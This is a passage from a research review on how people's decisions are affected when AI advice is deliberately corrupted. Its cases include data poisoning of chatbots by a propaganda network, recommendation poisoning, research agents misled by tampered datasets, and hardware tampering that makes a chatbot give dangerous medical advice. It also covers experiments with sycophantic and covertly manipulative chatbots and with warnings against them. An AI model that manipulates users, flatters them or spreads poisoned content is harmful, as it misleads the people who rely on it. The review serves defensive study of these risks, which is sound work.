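The audits also differ on the cause. The second attributes the citations to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have barely covered, so a chatbot searching for information finds little except propaganda. Its researchers argue that successful grooming would have affected answers on all kinds of subjects.

The two explanations are compatible. A propagandist has reason to write about subjects nobody else covers, because a chatbot then has nothing better to cite. The researchers note that someone can create a data void deliberately. Their results suggest that the network had not corrupted answers on well-covered subjects. To find out how much it changed answers on other subjects, they would have needed to compare each chatbot's answers with and without the network's pages among its sources.

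Neither audit tested how the answers affected readers. In the news-headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, a wrong verdict from an AI was enough to shift people's beliefs, so a person who received one of the 21 false answers might well have believed it. Most answers that cited Pravda sites without supporting the claim included a warning that the claim was unverified or linked to disinformation, but about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many people ask such questions.

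### False positions and false alarms in the cockpit

A GPS receiver calculates its position from faint satellite signals. Spoofing means broadcasting stronger fake signals so that the receiver calculates a false position or time. Most spoofing transmitters belong to militaries trying to divert drones and missiles. About 900 airline flights a day encounter some form of GPS interference, according to a researcher interviewed in Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*.

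OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which had 950 contributors from across the industry, found no case of anyone directly targeting a civilian aircraft. The pilots are bystanders, and nobody times the errors to exploit their trust. Spoofing incidents are therefore evidence of how people respond to deliberately corrupted information, but not of how they respond to an opponent who studies them.

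Some crews followed the false position without realising it. Controllers saw aircraft drift towards restricted areas after take-off, often without the crews noticing. Several crews reported almost landing on the wrong one of two parallel runways because the cockpit map had shifted.

Other crews had to deal with false alarms. An airliner's ground proximity warning system sounds a "pull up" warning when the aircraft seems about to hit terrain. Its look-ahead function uses GPS, so a false position can set it off at cruising altitude, and it may keep malfunctioning after the real signals return. *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tangel and FitzGerald, 2024) describes a captain who recognised a false "pull up" warning over Pakistan because he was flying at 32,000 feet. It also reports that some pilots pulled up unnecessarily.

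Controllers at one air traffic control centre filed 2,021 reports of GPS interference in the first seven months of 2024, according to figures the centre supplied to OPSGROUP. The reports included 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs that crews had not coordinated with controllers. The share of false warnings that crews obeyed could be much lower than eight in 36 (about 22%), because controllers would see a sudden climb on radar but might never hear about an alarm that a crew ignored.

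The clearest evidence of what pilots do during an attack comes from *A View from the Cockpit*, in which 30 qualified Airbus A320 pilots faced attacks on their collision avoidance, ground proximity and landing systems in a flight simulator. In 38% of cases, pilots switched off the affected safety system entirely. The attacks also increased the pilots' workload and their distrust of the system. An earlier version of the study, *Safety vs. Security* (2019), also asked pilots whether they would trust the attacked system later in the flight.

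Switching off a system that keeps raising false alarms can be sensible, but the pilot also loses its genuine warnings, just as the wary person in the earlier arithmetic lost good advice after the attack ended. A pilot can instead choose which alerts to trust. OPSGROUP points out that the basic ground proximity alerts use a radio altimeter, which spoofing does not affect, and advises crews to obey those alerts without delay even when they expect false ones from the GPS-based function.

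### Whether crews discount later warnings

Safety bodies think false alarms make crews slower to respond to real ones. OPSGROUP reports that false terrain warnings have become so common that crews treat warnings with suspicion and react late, and that trust in the system is "already eroded". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns in a guide that lost trust can be difficult to regain and may affect how crews respond to alerts, Hunt reports. The guide lists delayed or inaccurate responses among the possible effects, according to RNT Foundation's summary, *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026).

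These credible warnings come from people who read crew reports and talk to pilots, but none includes a count of genuine alarms that crews answered late. OPSGROUP also surveyed 1,997 people, nearly all of them pilots, and about 70% rated their concern about the effect on flight safety as very high or extreme. The survey measured concern among people who chose to respond, and a worried pilot might react faster to an alarm.

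A slow response is also hard to interpret, because pilots have received conflicting advice, and one who delays may have lost trust in the system or may be following that advice. FAA slides give pilots the option of ignoring false alerts or following the checklists and carrying out the mandatory evasive manoeuvres. Tangel and FitzGerald report that some airlines have told pilots in briefings that they may at times ignore false "pull up" commands. OPSGROUP recommends changing the standard procedure to allow a short evaluation, perhaps five seconds, before the pilot responds. Yet the European regulator EASA, in *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations* (2026), encourages helicopter pilots to treat every warning about the integrity of their navigation as real.

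### Why incident records rarely include the decision

Public databases of AI incidents contain little information about how these attacks affect users. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), from its incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. It gives the number of companies as more than 50, but Microsoft had counted about 50 prompts from 31 companies. It also treats biased recommendations as an established result, although Microsoft had mainly documented attempts. The AI Incident Database's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (2025) is a news story about NewsGuard's 33% figure, filed under an incident about the Pravda network. Neither entry identifies anyone who made a different decision because of an attack.

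Journalists can report an attack as soon as a security company announces it, but any decision it influences may be made weeks later and in private. A manager who buys software on a biased recommendation has no reason to connect the purchase with a button she once clicked. Her company's records will not show which product she would have chosen without the attack. Coding tools do log people's decisions, which is how Anthropic knows that users approve more than 90% of permission requests. But those logs do not show which requests were dangerous.

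Aviation keeps a record of crews' decisions, but nobody keeps an equivalent record of a person reading a chatbot's answer. After an Azerbaijan Airlines flight crashed in December 2024, investigators published a preliminary report that included voice logs. Hunt recounts that the crew lost GPS, reported "pull up" warnings near Grozny, tried twice to land in fog and then turned back. An investigator can follow the crew's decisions through that sequence. Vladimir Putin later said that Russian air-defence missiles had caused the crash, and two navigation experts told Hunt that GPS interference had kept the aircraft from landing earlier.

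Even in aviation, most encounters with spoofing are not investigated, and the record depends on people choosing to report them. OPSGROUP quotes crews who have stopped reporting spoofing because they see it so often.

Hidden attacks are especially likely to go unreported, because a victim who has been completely fooled doesn't know there is anything to report. When people notice something wrong, they may blame an ordinary malfunction. Each mislabelled case makes attacks look rarer and ordinary failures look more common, which makes any comparison of the harm from the two unreliable.

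Suppose that attackers tamper with an AI's advice 1,000 times, and people follow the bad advice in 300 cases and reject it in 700, so the true success rate is 30%. Half of the people who reject the advice report it, because they have noticed a problem, but only 5% of those who follow it ever find out and report it. The database then contains 350 failed attacks and 15 successful ones, which makes the success rate appear to be 4%.

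The database could also overstate the success rate. If it relied on news stories, and journalists covered half of the successful attacks but only 5% of the failed ones, it would contain 150 successes and 35 failures, an apparent success rate of 81%. Collecting ten times as many reports in the same way would not bring either figure closer to 30%.

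## Experiments on warnings, training and regained trust

Experiments on protective measures avoid the problem of missing reports, because researchers observe everyone exposed to the manipulation, including people who never notice it. Most recent experiments test warnings, and their results conflict.

### Warnings that did not reduce the influence

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues ran two experiments on a writing assistant that offers biased suggestions for finishing people's sentences (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some saw suggestions that favoured testing, and some read the AI's arguments as a list before they began. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point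 on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested text.

The second experiment tested warnings. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then asked them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some people about the bias before the writing task and others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Naaman says that "nothing helped".

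One reason may be that a general warning doesn't tell people the direction or size of the bias. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares the warning to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes, and reports that about three-quarters of the people with AI help found the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Another possible reason is that people adjusted their opinions to match what they had just written, and a warning about the AI gives them little reason to distrust their own essay.

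Warnings also did little against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot treated their behaviour as justified. They trusted it slightly less if a banner warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

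A small benefit is still possible. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect worth caring about, and their confidence intervals for participants' belief that they were right include reductions of up to about 0.2. Everyone talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment also cannot show how much influence a label could have removed.

### Warnings that did

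By contrast, a short notice reduced political persuasion by chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to chatbots instructed to change their views. Some first read that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Their views moved 48% less than those of people who read no notice (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In one of the two experiments, some people were also told which side the chatbot would argue, but this did not reduce persuasion significantly further.

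The true reduction could be larger, because the chatbot usually argued against a person's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time anyway. Suppose people without the notice moved four points and people with it moved two, but both groups would have moved one point without any chatbot. The notice then cut the chatbot's influence from three points to one, or by two-thirds rather than half. In absolute terms the reduction was small, about two points on a 100-point scale.

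Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested warnings given during a conversation. The 488 participants asked for advice from an AI that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. After the AI's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply, and they could click it to see the tactic explained. Beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's goal without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction.

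This is close to a best case, because the manipulative AI supplied the tags itself. Before each reply, it recorded which tactic it was about to use, and the interface displayed that plan. A real attacker would not disclose its tactics. When the researchers had a language model try to identify tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly matched those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. No group saw the notice without the tags, so it is unknown how much the tags added.

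In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with an AI that tried to steer them at ten scripted points. A separate model read each exchange, and when it detected manipulation, an animated dog barked and showed a prompt that the person could dismiss. People went along with 71.7% of the AI's attempts without the dog and 53.7% with it.

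Detection was easier than it would be against an attacker, because the detector's definitions closely matched the manipulative AI's instructions. To favour one hotel, for example, the AI had to describe it in two or three sentences and its rival in one. The detector's definition of this bias was describing one option in several sentences and the other in a single sentence.

People could also press a button to report manipulation, but 80% never reported a manipulative message, and the dog did not significantly change how often people reported one. The warnings did change what people chose, so a company that judged such a tool by counting user reports would miss that effect.

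Williams-Ceci suggested that warnings might need to appear alongside the biased text, and the two experiments that attached warnings to particular replies are consistent with this. But Orchinik and Rand's notice worked even though it came beforehand. The kind of influence may matter more than the timing of the warning. Someone who expects a sales pitch can discount a chatbot's arguments, but flattery and autocomplete suggestions do not look like arguments.

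In the three studies where warnings worked, nobody received the same warnings about an honest AI, so a warning that made people ignore everything the AI said would have received a perfect score. Each experiment also lasted a single session. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people stop noticing warnings they see on every answer, and that some read a line such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty.

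### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, received a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Defense One's article on the study, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), reports that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust a mistaken chatbot, but the study did not use a chatbot.

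On the easier aircraft, the estimated chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both estimates are adjusted for age, sex, trust in AI, background in AI and accuracy in practice rounds.

The difference is large, but nobody assigned people to training at random. West Point selects its students, and people who want to become officers may already differ from other people. The public sample came from nine countries and took part in 2022, while the cadets took part in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI errors familiar to many people. The adjustments do not account for country or year.

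The two groups also differed in skill at the task. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about the same as guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice accuracy helps, but five practice aircraft give only a crude measure of skill.

The analysis found no sign that cadets who knew more about AI followed wrong advice less often, so it provides no evidence that this knowledge protected them. A proper test would randomly assign cadets to take a course this year or next, and compare the two groups after the first has taken it but before the second does.

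Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of cases. This figure probably includes cases where people had agreed with the AI all along. If 702 members of the public each saw five easier aircraft and had an AI adviser for four in nine of them, there would be about 1,560 cases. The reported number is 1,592, so the researchers do not seem to have removed the agreements. It is therefore unclear from this result whether the cadets' scepticism led them to reject good advice.

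The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5% compared with 4.6%). This habit is sensible for ordinary failures, but it could help an attacker who tampers with a system after testing, because the system keeps its good test record.

### Randomised tests of training

Poonsiriwong and colleagues assigned training at random. Before the conversation, one group read a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation, and another read it and also wrote their own manipulative message. Neither group went along with significantly fewer of the AI's attempts to steer them. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the result is consistent with the study in which 100 example fakes clearly helped only one of five radiologists.

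Studies of general AI education have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes giving people direct experience of AI failures, on the model of vaccination, because facts about AI may not be enough. Writing a manipulative message, a limited version of this approach, made no clear difference in the experiment with the dog.

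### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing methods interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer by making people think at the moment of decision. One such method has people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such methods in an experiment with 199 people. Participants replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals with a similar-tasting one that had less. One group chose first, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion and could revise their choice. Another group waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only on request. Together, the three methods reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that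 helped most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

Later results are less encouraging. In one version of the experiment with the dog, people had to write a reply to each warning before they could continue. They followed 63.0% of the steers, not significantly different from when they saw no warning or one they could dismiss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy before they saw a biased AI's answer, and they still changed their answer in 32.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

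Many of the attacks described earlier worked on people who had given their own answer before they saw the AI's, including those who identified birds, played trivia or rated news headlines. Answering first could even help an attacker who wants people to abandon the AI, since someone who has just identified a gull is more likely to notice when the classifier calls it a sparrow. Answering first also cannot protect a radiologist whose scan no longer shows the tumour, because her first answer will be wrong too.

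When the AI is right, answering first can do harm by making people reluctant to change their answers. In the earlier example, the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%.

| | Switches in 60% of disagreements | Switches in 40% |
|---|---|---|
| AI working normally (90% right) | 82% | 78% |
| AI under attack (60% right) | 64% | 66% |

If answering first lowers her switch fraction from 60% to 40%, the team loses four correct answers per 100 on normal days and gains two per 100 during an attack. The method would increase correct answers overall only if more than two-thirds of the questions came during attacks. This assumes that she becomes more stubborn without getting better at spotting bad advice. If answering first also makes her better at spotting it, the loss on normal days could be much smaller, or even become a gain. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for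 Execution Plans* (2026) mentions that too much interruption can also add to mental load and reduce performance.

### Apologies and restored performance

Once engineers have fixed a compromised AI, people still have to decide whether to use it again. Most research on regaining trust concerns ordinary failures. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes an experiment with 240 people in which a robot responded to its mistakes with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to be trustworthy. After three mistakes, none of these fully repaired trust.

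Schelble and colleagues studied AI teammates that acted unethically, which is closer to an attack. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, an experimenter played the AI in a team with two other people, and unethical acts over three missions affected nearly every measure of trust. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* used written scenarios and found that violations affected trust regardless of which kind of ethical principle the AI broke.

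*Towards Ethical AI* tested apologies and denials in an experiment with 40 teams. An apology or a denial followed the AI's act in each of three missions, so a team with an unethical AI heard the same kind of response after each new offence. Because the AI's behaviour did not change after these responses, the results cannot predict how people would treat an AI that engineers had repaired.

Results for ordinary failures may not hold after an attack, partly because people may see an attack as a sign of bad intentions. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) cite psychological research in which the recovery of trust depended on both how people understood the offence and the response to it. Smith and colleagues' disclosures lowered people's ratings of the AI's ethics more than those of its capability. By contrast, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues tested explanations and expressions of regret after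 a robot failed to detect an approaching enemy, which looks like a lack of skill.

On the other hand, people might trust an AI again sooner if they learn that an outsider caused its errors. The bird experiment did not test this, because the researchers did not tell people that the errors were deliberate or that the attack was over. Smith and colleagues did tell everyone about the manipulation at the end. Trust in AI assistants in general then fell, whether or not people had received the disclosures, and the researchers did not try to restore it. An attack on one system may therefore also make people warier of others.

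Apologies and good performance, the usual ways to regain trust, are also weaker evidence after an attack, because an attacker who controls the AI can make it apologise or let it perform well for weeks. Evidence that the AI is safe again therefore has to come from outside it. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) proposes planting bait tasks to expose compromised team members, but the scheme has been tested only in simulation.

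## What no study has measured, and how it could be measured

Nobody knows how much harm manipulation causes, so it is hard to say how much a warning or a training course should achieve. For each gap, the table lists a number that an experiment or an audit could measure.

| What is missing | As a number | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of deliberate choice | Accuracy and reliance after an attack, minus the same after equally many ordinary errors | The bird experiment, which compared attacks with one another |
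| Recognition | Share of people who call an attack deliberate, minus the share who say the same of ordinary errors | Language models that labelled trivia games |
| Recovery | Decisions after a repair until reliance matches that of people who were never attacked | Apologies from robots and AI teammates |
| Effects over months | Change in reliance for each month of exposure | Eight weeks of covert political persuasion |
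| Effect on experts | Correct decisions lost when an expert sees an attacked AI's advice | Doctors given wrong advice by researchers |
| Effect with current agents | Share of an agent's manipulated results that its user accepts | Staged tasks and approval requests |
| Frequency in real use | Changed decisions per 100,000 decisions made with AI | Voluntary reports and detected attempts |

### Who has pointed to the gaps

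In 2022, the National Academies committee listed five research gaps on bias in human-AI teams, including how adversaries might exploit the biases of both people and AI. The committee was concerned that people start from an AI's recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it, instead of checking it independently. In older studies that the committee cites, people were 30% to 60% more likely to make errors when an AI advised them wrongly than when they had no advice. An attacker who corrupts the AI therefore also weakens the human check on it. The committee also called for research on how trust changes over time and how to repair it. Its research objective on attacks covers how to prevent them and how defenders could exploit biases for cyber defence, but not whether a deliberate error does more harm than an accidental one.

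RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the UK Foreign Office, examines five scenarios in which someone attacks AI used by armed forces or in critical infrastructure. It finds that people may be unable to tell an attack from a normal malfunction, which could lead states to misjudge one another. A near miss in spring 2026 shows how this could happen. A false intelligence report produced with a chatbot's help almost led the US military to board a Chinese ship, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. There is no suggestion that anyone had tampered with the chatbot, but tampering could have produced the same report. RAND recommends reviews after serious incidents. Its scenarios cannot show how often people mistake an attack for a malfunction, or the reverse.

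Researchers have done little work on decisions in particular. Of the nine relevant papers Fan and colleagues found in their literature search, they put four under trust in AI, three under ethical and social implications, two under human perception and none under the impact on decision-making.

### How close existing studies come

The gap is narrowest for experts. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested how far physicians follow wrong advice from a language model. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the advice shown to one randomly chosen group, which resembles an attack, and showed the other group advice without errors. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, and those who received the flawed advice did significantly worse,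 according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead doctors who have studied AI. But it compared wrong advice with error-free advice, which is better than what doctors really get, because GPT-4o makes mistakes even when nobody interferes with it. A third group that received the same number of the model's own mistakes would have shown how much harm came from the choice of errors.

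The best recent figures on AI agents measure only the agents' behavior. *Magyar kutató figyelmeztet* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, reports that Bálint Gyevnár, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah tested whether research agents would use manipulated datasets with misleading descriptions. Across 450 runs with agents based on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agents downloaded the manipulated data in 84% of runs, reached false or misleading conclusions in 50%, and noticed the tampering in 6%.

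No scientist had to decide whether to believe those conclusions. Scientists would accept a false result in 40% of runs if they rejected one in five of the false conclusions, but in only 5% if they rejected nine in ten. The harm depends as much on this unknown rejection rate as on the 50% of runs that produced false conclusions. Newer models have also replaced the three that the researchers tested.

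Security researchers sometimes assume how people will respond to a manipulated AI rather than measure it. The company Eclypsium tampered with the hardware running a chatbot, which then told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Its researchers say that a user would not know about the tampering, but the Scripps News account mentions no test with users. A person in severe pain might well go to hospital anyway.

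The language models that Musaffar and colleagues used to label trivia games also provide evidence on whether an attack can be recognised as deliberate. They were right about four times in five, but their instructions described the attacker's strategy, including that a malicious assistant may side with the players who are wrong when the team is divided. A real victim would not have that description. According to a University of Nebraska at Omaha project on infrastructure, researchers are concerned about people's ability to detect hacked AI agents, which is a reason to test whether people can recognise a deliberate attack.

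A useful study would measure both how often people call an attack deliberate and how often they call an ordinary error deliberate. Suppose the rates are 40% for attacks and 30% for ordinary errors. If one in every 100 faulty systems is under attack, only about 1% of the accusations will be correct. Reporting the 40% alone would make people seem much better at detecting attacks than they are. For a navy deciding whether a rival has sabotaged its systems, a false accusation could be more dangerous than a missed attack.

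### Why the speed of recovery matters

In the earlier worked example, an attack caused nine extra errors while it lasted, and the person's later wariness caused another nine over about 113 questions. That calculation assumed that her wariness never faded. If it halved every 50 questions, it would cause about six extra errors in total, fewer than the attack itself. If it halved every 100 questions, it would cause about 12. Nobody has measured how quickly wariness fades after a compromised AI is repaired, so nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

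Simulations cannot show whether a human analyst would trust a repaired vehicle again. In the simulated missions of Wan and colleagues, bait tasks and related defences reduced the rate of compromise by up to 70%, and 60% of missions succeeded even under frequent attack. However, trust in those missions is a number that the program updates by a rule.

Recovery may also differ over months, especially for people who have stopped using the AI and cannot see that it has improved. Most of the experiments with human participants lasted a single session. The eight-week persuasion experiment measured political opinions, but a person can keep using a chatbot for other things regardless of what it says about economic policy.

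### How often it happens

Better incident reports would help investigators understand individual attacks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) is about incident reporting for compromised agents. But voluntary reports cannot establish how often attacks succeed, because people who notice an attack and people who fall for it are not equally likely to report it.

A random audit could measure how often tampering with an AI system harms its users' decisions. A company would select sessions at random, whether or not anyone had complained, and reviewers would look for tampering and check what the user did next. If reviewers find no harmful case in n sessions, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 sessions. Reviewers would still miss any manipulation they could not recognise and any decision the user made outside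 the session.

Companies have little obligation to collect this kind of evidence. In medicine, rules focus on algorithmic bias and normal operating conditions but do not require tests against attackers, according to *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks*.

### A matched-error experiment

One experiment could measure three things: the effect of deliberate choice, recognition, and the first stage of recovery. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so the experiment would also be useful to people who study ordinary failures.

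Suppose each participant answers 60 questions with an AI's help, giving an answer before and after seeing the advice. In the first 20 questions, everyone sees the same advice, which is right 18 times. In the middle 20, the experiment divides people at random:

| Group | The AI's errors in the middle 20 questions |
|---|---|
| No errors | None |
| Random errors | Six, on questions drawn by lot |
| Chosen errors | Six, on questions the attacker selects |

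In the last 20 questions, the AI is again right on the same 18 for everyone. The difference between the groups with no errors and random errors is the harm done by the errors themselves, and the difference between the groups with random and chosen errors is the extra harm done by an attacker. The last phase needs a few errors because if the AI were always right, as it was in the final phase of the bird experiment, people could not trust it too much.

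Researchers would have to choose the attacker's aim in advance because it determines whether the errors fall on easy or hard questions. If they averaged results across attacks with opposite aims, the effects on reliance could cancel out even if both attacks worked.

Another difficulty is that an attacker who adapts to each person may attack one person four times and another eight. The researchers could pair each attacked person with someone in the random-error group and give both the same number of errors. They should also add a fourth group, whose AI makes six errors typical of a real, unattacked model, because random errors make a cleaner comparison but are less realistic.

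Accuracy and reliance can be measured from participants' answers, and their first answers make it possible to calculate separate switch fractions for good and bad advice. Suspicion should be measured with a separate question at the end, because asking sooner would prompt it. Participants could first describe what they noticed in their own words, then choose between chance, a technical fault and deliberate interference as the explanation. Responses from the random-error group would show how often people suspect an attacker when there is none.

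To study recovery, the researchers could tell some people before the last phase that engineers had fixed a fault, tell others that engineers had stopped an attack, and tell the rest nothing. If they assigned these messages at random within each group, they could separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the explanation. Only people told nothing could give a useful answer to the question about suspicion.

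### How many people it would take

Suppose people follow the AI in 75% of decisions after random errors, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 70% after chosen ones. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the fall if it is real. With one decision per person, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250 people.

Asking each person for 20 decisions helps, but less than twentyfold, because some people follow the AI more than others whatever it does. If the correlation between two decisions by the same person is 0.1, the number becomes

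1,250 × (1 + 19 × 0.1) ÷ 20 ≈ 180 people.

The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Difference to detect | Decisions per person | Correlation | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance 75% or 70% | 1 | – | 1,250 |
| Reliance 75% or 70% | 20 | 0.1 | 180 |
| Reliance 75% or 70% | 20 | 0.3 | 420 |
| Reliance 75% or 70% | 100 | 0.1 | 140 |
| Reliance 75% or 60% | 20 | 0.1 | 22 |
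| Suspicion 10% or 20% | 1 answer | – | 200 |
| Suspicion 10% or 15% | 1 answer | – | 680 |

Three groups of 180 make 540 people, which is an affordable number to recruit online. Having each person make 100 decisions instead of 20 would cut only about 40 people from each group and would probably exhaust the rest. Measuring suspicion takes many people because each person can be surprised only once.

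The effect on reliance in the bird experiment (η² = 0.021) is another starting point for choosing a sample size. To detect an effect that large, a comparison of two conditions needs about 366 people in all. An experiment with 225 participants, as many as the bird experiment had, has only about a 60% chance of detecting it. A first significant result also tends to overstate the true effect, and if the real η² were half as large, the comparison would need about 740 people.

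Testing whether trust has recovered requires a separate sample-size calculation, because failing to find a difference between the attacked and unattacked groups does not prove that trust has returned. Researchers would have to show that the difference in reliance on the AI is smaller than some small margin. If both groups actually rely on the AI 75% of the time, a study with about 190 people per group, each making 20 decisions, would have an 80% chance of showing that any gap is under 5 percentage points.

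A study over several months would have to recruit extra people because some will drop out. If a fifth leave, it would need to start with 225 people to finish with 180. Those who lose trust in the AI may be the most likely to drop out, which would make it look as if trust had recovered. Researchers should therefore treat stopping use of the AI as an outcome and keep following the people who stop.

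Recruiting 540 radiologists is impractical, so a study of experts could look for larger effects instead. By the table's estimates, about 22 people per group would be enough to detect a fall from 75% to 60%. Effects that large are plausible, because wrong suggestions have strongly swayed radiologists in earlier experiments. However, the extra effect of choosing the wrong suggestions deliberately may be much smaller than the effect of their being wrong, and a null result would not rule out a smaller effect.

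### Deceiving people at work

The most realistic test would be to secretly tamper with an AI that professionals use every day. In a hospital, this would put patients at risk without their consent.

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a more careful version, in which an organisation plants mistakes in an AI's advice to find out whether its staff catch them, much as companies send employees fake scam emails. Drills in a test environment are safer, but unannounced drills during normal work show how people really behave. A manager could time the drills to avoid emergencies, or doctors could have the power to suspend them. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills for nuclear command and control. Their proposal has no data yet on whether drills work.

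An employee who clicks on the link in a fake scam email harms nobody, because the link leads nowhere, but a doctor who believes a planted diagnosis may act on it before anyone steps in. Live drills are easiest to justify when the planted output cannot take effect. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, for example, the dangerous command never ran. A hospital could do something similar by adding a past patient's scan, with a known diagnosis, to a radiologist's list and removing it after the report, though this would still take time away from current patients.

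Drills may also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff could become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools their employer does not monitor. An employer that runs a drill with obvious mistakes is in effect repeating the attack from the bird experiment on its own staff.

They recommend a debriefing after each drill, which is right for the staff but complicates research on recovery. Once people know that the errors were planted, their trust no longer recovers as it would after an undiscovered attack. Leaving them deceived for months would be hard to justify. Researchers could more easily study recovery after an announced repair, which many users would also experience if a company found and disclosed an attack.

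Using simulated patients avoids most of the danger. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how urgently simulated patients needed care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but performance fell sharply when the predictions were badly wrong, even when notes on the patient's data did not support those predictions. The laboratory's projects usually have 20 to 30 participants, but it recruited more for this study by linking it to a course activity. Other researchers could do the same to recruit enough trainees for a matched-error experiment. With only 12 licensed nurses, however, the study is weak evidence about experienced staff.

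Simulators can also reproduce the pressure of real work. Baker and colleagues gave drone operators in virtual reality a heavy workload and systematically misleading AI cues, and the accuracy of their majority vote fell to 42.6%, worse than chance. Combining the operators' decisions using brain signals recorded before each response raised accuracy to 68.3%, but the researchers tested this method only by reanalysing the recordings. Operators who received the same number of misleading cues at random would have made a good comparison.

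People in a simulator know that their mistakes will not hurt anyone. They may take less care for that reason, or more care because they know that researchers are watching. A small live study with harmless planted errors could estimate how much their performance at work differs from their performance in the simulator. If the same radiologists caught about as many errors in both settings, researchers would have better grounds for applying the results of larger simulations to hospitals.
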